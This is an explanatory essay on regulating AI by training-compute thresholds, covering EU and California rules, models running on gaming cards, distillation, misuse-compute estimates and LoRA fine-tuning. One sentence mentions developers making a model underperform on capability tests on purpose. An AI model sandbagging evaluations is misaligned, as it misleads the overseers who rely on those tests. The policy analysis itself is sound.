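# Regulating AI in distributed, locally owned and imported hardware

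## Why AI rules are tied to the computing power used in training

Lawmakers in the European Union and California decide which AI models need the closest oversight largely by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The United States federal government did the same for about fifteen months, under an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The method suits companies that train models in large data centres and sell access to them over the internet, but it works less well for the people who now run models on their own phones and laptops, retrain downloaded models for their own purposes, or pool computers in distant places to train new ones. Much of the hardware they use comes from abroad.

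### Training, weights and inference

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Even a small model has billions of them, and together they determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, computers run huge amounts of text through the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computers compare the model's predictions with the real text and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The longest stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of material.

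Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A single request uses very little computation, but a popular model receives many requests. Over time, their total compute can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. Inference also needs no connection to the place of training, because every copy of the weights can run on separate hardware. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can download and use the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

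Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Training compute is a total, while chip speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Lawyers sometimes confuse the two. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the EU and US thresholds in operations per second, although both count total operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to convert speed into a total using Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

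For many language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about chips at all:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working back through the network to find how each weight should change takes about four more operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

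For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Inference skips the backward step, so each output token takes about 16 billion operations. The model would have to process about 45 trillion tokens before inference had used as much computation as training.

A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached in practice. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that the chip reaches half of it. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 400,000 chip-hours, or seventeen days on a thousand H100s. Providers may use either method, so long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%.

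### The thresholds in force

The United States set the first working threshold with Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the weights and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. That order is no longer in force. California's legislature passed the state's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The two most important regimes of this kind now set different thresholds.

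The lower of the two tiers in the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no number to define them, but the European Commission's guidelines include models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It changed the figure from the one in its consultation draft after dropping reference models that academics and non-profits had trained purely for research.

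The Commission's own reference cases show that training compute is only loosely related to model size. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, just under the 10^23 threshold, while one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23, just over it, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. The threshold is also only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only for transcription stays outside the category, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can fall inside it. The guidelines do not bind providers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

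Providers in this tier must write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence has to provide only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model carries systemic risk (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

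The Act's upper tier covers models with systemic risk, and the Act itself sets a compute threshold for it. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The notice can be due before training starts, because a developer has to reserve chips in advance and so can estimate the total compute.

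A provider may contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. Arguing that safeguards make the model safe will not work, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

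The rules for which compute counts towards a threshold matter as much as the threshold itself. For its upper tier, the EU counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including data the developer later discarded. It excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments. It also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model that the developer then uses to teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation.

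These duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

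There is an open debate in Brussels about whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of it, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had made no commitment. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when technical progress makes this necessary. The figure is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act (European Commission, *Article 51*).

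California set its threshold ten times higher. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a frontier model is a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains one, or begins to, is a frontier developer. The text of the law, in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also classes a frontier developer as "large" and gives it heavier duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

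Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

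The revenue test spares small firms the heaviest paperwork, but it doesn't extend the law to models trained with less than 10^26 operations, so a very rich company with a model at 9 × 10^25 has no obligations under these provisions. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points to a comparison with New York's RAISE Act, which gives a sense of where other American law may go.

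| Line | Where it applies | Main consequence | The 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, Commission guidelines | Probably a general-purpose model: documentation, copyright policy, training summary | 7.2 times the line |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, AI Act | Presumed systemic risk: notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | About one fourteenth of the line |
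| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Under one hundredth of the line |

So the developer of the model in this example has the EU's basic duties but none from California. The model is far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. To reach it, the developer would need either about 208 trillion training tokens, fourteen times as many, with the same 8 billion parameters, or about 111 billion parameters with the same 15 trillion tokens.

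### Why regulators chose compute

The case for tying rules to compute begins with scaling laws, the measured relationships between training resources and the error in a model's predictions. Using more compute to train models with more parameters on more data has reduced that error fairly smoothly and predictably. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that all-or-nothing scoring can produce such jumps. Either way, a regulator who knows the training compute can make a reasonable guess at a model's basic abilities before anyone has tested it.

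The practical advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model and the number of users is unknown until release. Compute is also easy to calculate, and because chips are expensive, a high threshold mostly affects firms that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to cheat. A developer who cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model, which roughly meets the regulator's aim.

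Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for danger and want to use it as an initial filter. Models above a compute threshold get attention and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards they need. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, because notifying a regulator about a harmless model is a small burden. It does much less to catch dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be tested. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they leave part of that problem to other laws.

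Heim and Koessler also disagree with the EU about which computation to count. They would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and because other people may fine-tune the same model many times. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their figures date from 2024, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward that comes after pre-training. The EU and California both count it, and that now looks like the better choice.

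A second reason for the interest in compute concerns enforcement more than measurement. Training runs on physical machines, while data and algorithms are information that people can copy at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make those machines a useful point of control.

Large clusters are detectable, but detection gets much harder as they get smaller. On the Commission's assumptions about speed and use, a developer would need about 23,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. At a rated 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 16 megawatts, and the installation would need a large building and a high-capacity grid connection. The worked model would need only about 170 H100s for the same hundred days, which is a couple of dozen servers.

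Access to chips is excludable, which means a seller or a government can refuse to supply them. American export controls rely on this, although their thresholds apply to chip performance, not model training. Chips are also quantifiable. They come in units with known speeds, so an inspector who knows how many ran and for how long can check a developer's claim about total compute. A cloud company that rents out the chips could make the same check without seeing the model or its data.

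Finally, the supply of advanced AI chips is concentrated in a few companies. Sastry and colleagues describe a supply chain in which Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC produces them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC needs. But the rest of the chain spans many countries. Bernabei and colleagues trace its metals, gases and equipment across Europe, Asia and South Africa, and conclude that effective compute governance has to be international.

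The EU and California laws that set training-compute thresholds both start with the developer's own calculation of the compute it used. Neither law meters chips or keeps a register of their owners. California's SB 53 does tell the Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review, whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under the law's definition.

### Four assumptions behind the thresholds

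A training compute threshold covers the right models only if capability follows training compute. There is some reason to worry that it won't, because by one estimate in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. Researchers dispute how well a fixed threshold can track risk as algorithms improve, and whether it should be raised or lowered. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while the growing number of smaller developers who can reach it is a reason to raise it.

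The developer also has to stay in control of the model. The EU expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, from the start of pre-training through its release and use. A company can do this while the model runs on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off, but it can't do any of these things to a copy on somebody else's laptop. That person can also retrain the copy, and under the EU guidelines someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

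A third requirement is that training happens in a few large places under one owner. The Act's early-notification rule depends on this because it is based on the assumption that someone plans the run and allocates the chips in advance. Any outside check on the total computing used also depends on it. An inspector can add up chip-hours at one site or on one cloud account, but if twenty owners each contribute part of the run, no single owner's records show the total.

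The regulator also needs someone within its jurisdiction to address. Under EU rules, a provider anywhere in the world has duties once it places a general-purpose model on the Union market, and a provider based outside the Union must first appoint a representative inside it. But a fine works only against a company with turnover, and an order to withdraw a model works only if someone is able to withdraw it. The Act also defines supply to the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it is free of charge. A loose group of volunteers who train a model together and post its weights online may have no turnover, representative or commercial activity, and the file may already be on thousands of computers by the time an official writes to them.

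## What small devices can run, and why training thresholds miss it

Whether a computer can run a downloaded model at a useful speed depends mostly on memory. The computer reads through the model's weights for every token it produces, so they need to fit in the fast memory beside its processor. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so a model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 32 GB.

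### Getting a model onto a small device

Quantisation closes most of that gap by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits the same model needs 30 GB, and at 4 bits it needs 15 GB. The weights become less exact, but Janapa Reddi reports in *Generative AI at the Edge* that large models lose very little quality under recent 8-bit and 4-bit methods. Anyone can quantise a model after its release. This does not change the training compute, so the model stays on the same side of every training threshold even when 4-bit storage cuts the memory it needs by three quarters.

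In distillation, a developer trains a new, smaller "student" model to imitate answers collected from a large "teacher" model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model that it had trained on answers from its own, much larger R1. It scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Alibaba's own model of that size, released four months earlier, scored 47%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

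The EU's count of training compute leaves out the teacher model's own training, so a student model can learn much of what an expensive teacher learned and still have a low total. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes this way of staying under the 10^25 FLOP threshold but adds that it may not work, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model on other evidence, such as benchmarks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the main ways capable models could stay below a threshold.

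A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, so each token takes about as much arithmetic as it would in an ordinary model a tenth of the size. This makes the model fast, but the computer still has to keep all 235 billion parameters in memory because the next token may need any of the groups. That takes nearly 120 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. The design suits small devices better when the whole model is small. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same family, has about 30 billion parameters, uses only 3 billion per token, and fits on a gaming graphics card.

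The same design also lowers training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 235-billion-parameter model took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By the usual formula, a dense model of that size trained on the same text would have needed nearly eleven times as much, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Janapa Reddi roughly sorts models by the hardware they need. Models with fewer than a billion parameters suit phones and tablets, and those with one to ten billion suit high-end phones or a single graphics card. Models with ten to a hundred billion typically need server-class chips, and larger ones run only in large cloud installations. He assumes about two bytes per parameter, but quantisation to 4 bits moves many models down a class. A small model can also make up for some missing knowledge by searching a database or the web before it answers.

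### How far small models trail the best ones

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match the leading models. To find the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold, Epoch started with the card's 32 GB of memory, which is 29.8 GiB in the binary units that computers use. It set aside 6.6 GiB for the model's working record of a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for supporting software. The rest holds roughly 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Epoch then compared the best open models that fit on each period's gaming cards with the best models of any kind on four measures, and fitted a trend to each group. The lag is the average time between the two trends.

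| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on a wide range of academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by users who compare two models' answers | 12.4 months |

A graphics card that cost under $2,500 could run models that matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, for example, has 32 billion parameters and scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of December 2024, had scored 75%.

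Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its results are consistent with this, since the lag is by far the longest on the measure based on users' votes, though those votes also have flaws. The memory budget is also generous for long tasks, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. The record of the conversation then grows to about 15 GiB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. However, small models' user ratings were rising faster than those of frontier models, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

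Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its work on the subject, lists no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, is a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, which is about the right size for consumer hardware. Its score of 144.9 falls between those of two leading models from early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April), which suggests a lag of ten months to a year. This is only one model, and the margin of error on its score runs from 141 to 151, but nothing here suggests that the lag has vanished or grown much.

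Open-weight models as a whole are closer to the frontier than the ones that fit on a gaming card. Epoch found in May 2026 that the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. This figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch says its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best work. In October 2026, Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

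The two lags describe different situations, though people often confuse them. The four-month figure applies to anyone who can buy or rent servers, including companies, governments and well-funded criminals. For one person with a gaming PC, the lag is six to twelve months. A rule aimed at home use has to address models such as the 32-billion-parameter ones above. The strongest open models are a separate problem, and a regulator may still be able to deal with a data centre or cloud company that runs them.

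### What harmful use of small models would take

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) tried to estimate how quickly small models are gaining capabilities and how much computing power a harmful campaign would need. Puri works at RAND, an American research organisation, and the paper is a preprint that argues for a position. He defines "low-compute" models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

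For the first part, Puri downloaded results for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share such models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of instruction-following, mathematics, science and several kinds of reasoning, and set five target averages from 30% to 50%. For each target and date, he took all the models that had passed the target by then and noted their 25th-percentile size, meaning that a quarter of them were smaller. At the 35% target, this size fell roughly tenfold in a year. It also fell substantially at the other four targets, and the curves were similar when he analyzed each test separately.

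The tenfold figure agrees in direction with Epoch's work, which uses different tests and a different method, but I would not build a rule on the exact rate. A score of 35% was modest even on this leaderboard, where the best model reached 52%. According to Epoch, the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so its results predate most of the small reasoning models in Epoch's own comparison. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned models to the tests. The 25th percentile also depends on what people choose to upload, and many small variants from hobbyists could lower it without any real advance.

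For the second part, Puri chose four kinds of harm with real precedents: email fraud against a company, political disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, and fake sexual images. He estimated how much text, sound or imagery each one involved and measured the computation on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Because the details were uncertain, he ran many simulations with different model sizes and quantities of output, then widened the ranges tenfold in both directions. For every kind of harm, much of the range fell within what a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, can do. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest estimates, and Puri says they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

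These estimates of computation don't show whether the output would work on anyone. Puri says that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for the campaigns he studied. He cites experiments in which people recognised fake images or synthetic speech from very small models only about 60% of the time, and one in which a 7-billion-parameter model was about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. His evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a large closed model. He connects it to small models only by noting that several open models of up to 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on users' votes.

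Puri then asked whether governments could tighten limits on computing power enough to make such campaigns impossible. He compared the campaigns with five ordinary workloads and reported that every workload needed more computation than every campaign, but his own figures do not support this. The last two rows below are calculated from his ranges for model size and text length, at two operations per parameter for each output token.

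| Workload | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day's email at a 1,000-person company | 100 to 1,000 |
| Object recognition during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training an advertising recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |
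| Email fraud campaign (text only) | about 1,000 to 750,000 |
| Disinformation campaign (text only) | about 10,000 to 600,000 |

The call centre needs less than either campaign. In the email-screening row, Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 instead of 10 million. Correcting this error raises the row to about 10,000 trillion operations, still far below the top of the campaign ranges. The figures do show that harmful and ordinary uses overlap heavily, as the paper's introduction states. That weaker claim is enough for Puri's purpose, because a cap on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a good deal of biology and commerce.

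His comparison is about limits on using chips, though, while the EU and California thresholds are about training models. The largest text campaign in the table takes less than a ten-millionth of 10^25 FLOP. A training threshold could never apply to such a campaign directly. It could only put duties on whoever trained the model, before the campaign's operators got it.

### The argument for lower thresholds

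Those who conclude from evidence like this that thresholds should come down are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Models that run on small devices can do serious harm, or soon will.
2. Developers train these models with less compute than the present thresholds.
3. A lower threshold would separate the dangerous models from the many harmless ones.
4. Duties on the developers would then reduce the harm.

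Small models can already do serious harm through fraud and fake sexual images. DeepNude, a 2019 app that used a lightweight image model to make fake nudes of real people, was downloaded over 95,000 times in its first week. But the EU's upper tier and California's law are mainly about rarer and much larger harms. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds from the AI news site Transformer, describes these as risks that today's models don't yet pose but later ones might, and accepts that thresholds are a poor tool against sexual imagery or racial bias. Lowering a compute threshold to catch DeepNude would be a strange response, because the threshold would then cover almost every model in existence.

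The best recent evidence on larger harms comes from cyber security, though it concerns open models in general, not small ones. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If abilities like this reach gaming cards about as quickly as benchmark scores have, they could arrive within a year or so. That pace is very uncertain, because long technical tasks need the long working memory that small devices lack. Heim and Koessler also point out that the danger of a given capability changes over time, depending on how many people want to misuse it and how well defenders have prepared. The same model might therefore do more or less damage a year after it first appears.

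There is little doubt that these models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A dense model with 40 billion parameters, about the largest that fits on Epoch's card, would pass that threshold only if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens. Even some of the strongest open models that need servers are below it. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026 that scores 148 on its index, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-4, from 2023, is above the threshold at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither of its two versions in Epoch's table scores above 126.

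Training thresholds may not always miss small models, because developers make these models more capable partly by training them on far more text, which takes more compute. Epoch found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models had grown about threefold a year since 2022. If that continues, some models that fit on a gaming graphics card will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if the law doesn't change.

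### Hooker's objection and the reply to it

The main academic dispute about thresholds bears on the third premise, that a lower threshold would pick out the dangerous models. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models and so has a stake in how they are regulated. Cohere's briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay.

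Hooker reports that small models now routinely beat much bigger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, she found a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters that scored below the best model under that size. She attributes the trend to better training data and better methods, including techniques applied after pre-training or while the model is running. In an early example from Janapa Reddi, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback to those of the original, which was over a hundred times larger.

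Part of this evidence doesn't show what it is meant to, because thresholds count training compute and Hooker's comparisons count parameters. The 8-billion-parameter example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took three times as much compute as Epoch estimates for Falcon's 40-billion-parameter version. So when a small recent model beats a large old one, the small one may well have used more compute.

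Epoch's compute estimates support her case better than the parameter counts do. Four open models released between April 2024 and January 2026 took between 2.3 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, yet their scores on the capabilities index range from 121 to 148. That spread is over three times the present gap between open and closed models. Their training compute differs by a factor of only 2.5, so most of the difference in scores must come from better methods and data. A training threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered all four, including a 2024 Mistral model that is now far behind.

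Hooker also complained that the laws did not specify how to count FLOP, which left loopholes. The European Commission has since published detailed counting rules, so this objection is now much weaker in the EU. Her complaint that no government had justified its choice of threshold is still fair. She also argued that regulators can't know whether a threshold is in the right place, because researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. This applies to a lower threshold at least as much as to a high one.

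Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker by name in a revised version of their paper. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its abilities, and abilities predict risk, but each of these links is loose. They still defend compute as a first filter, because they think a crude measure is acceptable as long as its consequences are provisional and impose little burden. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess their risks once they reach 45 million users in the Union, even though a platform doesn't become dangerous at exactly that number.

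They also argue that the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Capability tests come closer to measuring risk, but they come late, and a developer can cheat by making a model underperform on purpose. "Effective compute", which adjusts the total for better algorithms, has no agreed definition. Transformer adds that without some cheap filter, a regulator would have to demand dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which small companies could not afford.

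I think Heim and Koessler's case for having thresholds is stronger than the case against. Epoch estimates that, of two models released in the summer of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 only 6.6 × 10^25, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, training compute did not show which model was more capable, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still have selected both, since both are far above it.

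But this defence is much weaker for a threshold set among smaller models than for one at the frontier, where a few models are far larger than the rest. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold below the frontier as a very cautious option and the one most likely to catch harmless models, although they say it could become justified if society fails to adapt as capabilities spread. A lower threshold would also cover more small companies and universities.

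The number of models is already a problem at the present thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. A threshold of 10^24 would cover even more models, and most of the additions would be unremarkable.

Hooker's own remedy is a threshold that adjusts automatically to select a fixed share of each year's models. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would not help with small devices either. As the largest training runs grew, the threshold would rise too, and the models that people run at home would fall further below it. Her second suggestion, an index that combines several measures of risk, could in principle cover a small model with unusual abilities, but it would require much of the testing that compute thresholds are meant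 to avoid.

### What a lower line could achieve

Even a well-placed threshold helps only if the duties it triggers are effective. These duties fall on the developer, and for an open-weight model they matter most before release, while the developer still controls the weights. Testing might lead a developer to withhold a model or remove dangerous material from its training data.

The burden of a lower threshold depends on which duties come with it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules that restrict what developers may do from rules that only require them to register or report. Restrictions need careful weighing of costs and benefits. If a threshold for registration or reporting is set in the wrong place, some companies file unnecessary paperwork, and the government learns much more about what developers are building. The paper adds that compute and cost thresholds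 may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

The argument for lower thresholds is therefore reasonable for reporting but weak for the full set of duties. In the EU, lowering the 10^25 threshold to 10^24 would impose adversarial testing, security and incident reporting on developers of ordinary open models, who would also lose their exemption from technical documentation. The EU's lower threshold, 10^23, already covers most useful small models, including the 8-billion-parameter example, but the documentation exemption means the Commission receives little technical information about the open ones. A short report on the results of basic safety tests would fill more of that gap than a new threshold would. The Commission can already designate models below the 10^25 threshold, which allows it to deal with the occasional small model with exceptional abilities.

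### Running many copies

Using more computation when a model runs is another way round a training threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained with less than the threshold could perform as well as one above it if its user lets it work longer on each problem or make many attempts. The paper describes this as a threat to the whole approach. A threshold that also counted this computation would depend on how each person uses the model, which the developer can't know in advance. However, performance levels off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation, so an old model given 100,000 times as much may waste most of it.

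Small devices are poorly suited to this route because long reasoning and many parallel attempts need memory and speed. In Epoch's memory budget for the RTX 5090, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.6 GiB and the supporting software another 2. The remaining 14 GiB has room for two conversations of 8,000 tokens at 6.6 GiB each. On those assumptions, running a thousand conversations at once would take about 500 cards, costing over a million dollars. Engineers can reduce the memory each conversation needs, so the real number of cards could be much lower, but it would still be far more than one person's PC could hold.

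Some harms depend on large amounts of computing power much more than others. Puri accepts that limits on computing power would hinder mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones, where more chips mean more damage. The same should hold for large numbers of AI agents working around the clock. But the disinformation campaign Puri took as his model consisted of about 65,000 short posts over two weeks. A single machine can produce that much text one post at a time, so such a campaign doesn't need hundreds of chips.

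## Local fine-tuning and who answers for a changed model

Someone who has a model's weights on their own computer can retrain the model as well as run it. A clinic might teach it medical abbreviations, and a novelist might teach it a style. The new version behaves differently from the one the developer tested, and the developer may never learn that it exists. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the person who changed the model takes on any of the developer's duties.

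### How people retrain a model

Full fine-tuning repeats the pre-training procedure on a much smaller set of text and may adjust every weight. This needs far more memory than running the model. In a common set-up, the computer holds about 16 bytes per weight: the weight itself at two levels of precision, the latest correction to it, and two running averages of earlier corrections. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples therefore needs about 128 GB, four times the memory of an RTX 5090.

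Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this cost. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two much thinner matrices:

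W′ = W + B × A

Here W is the frozen matrix and W′ the changed one. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, while A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The person doing the training chooses r, the rank. At a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W. Across all the main matrices of such a model, this comes to about 42 million trainable numbers, or half a percent of the total. Only these numbers require extra training memory, so the job fits on a gaming graphics card. The finished correction, called an adapter, is a file of under 100 MB that people can share separately from the model.

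Two thin matrices can produce only fairly simple changes to W, but Hu and colleagues found that these were usually enough. On GPT-3, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning with up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers. LoRA saves less arithmetic than memory, because the computer still has to work forward and backward through the whole model for each token. It skips only calculating a change for every frozen weight, which cuts the usual six operations per parameter per token to about four.

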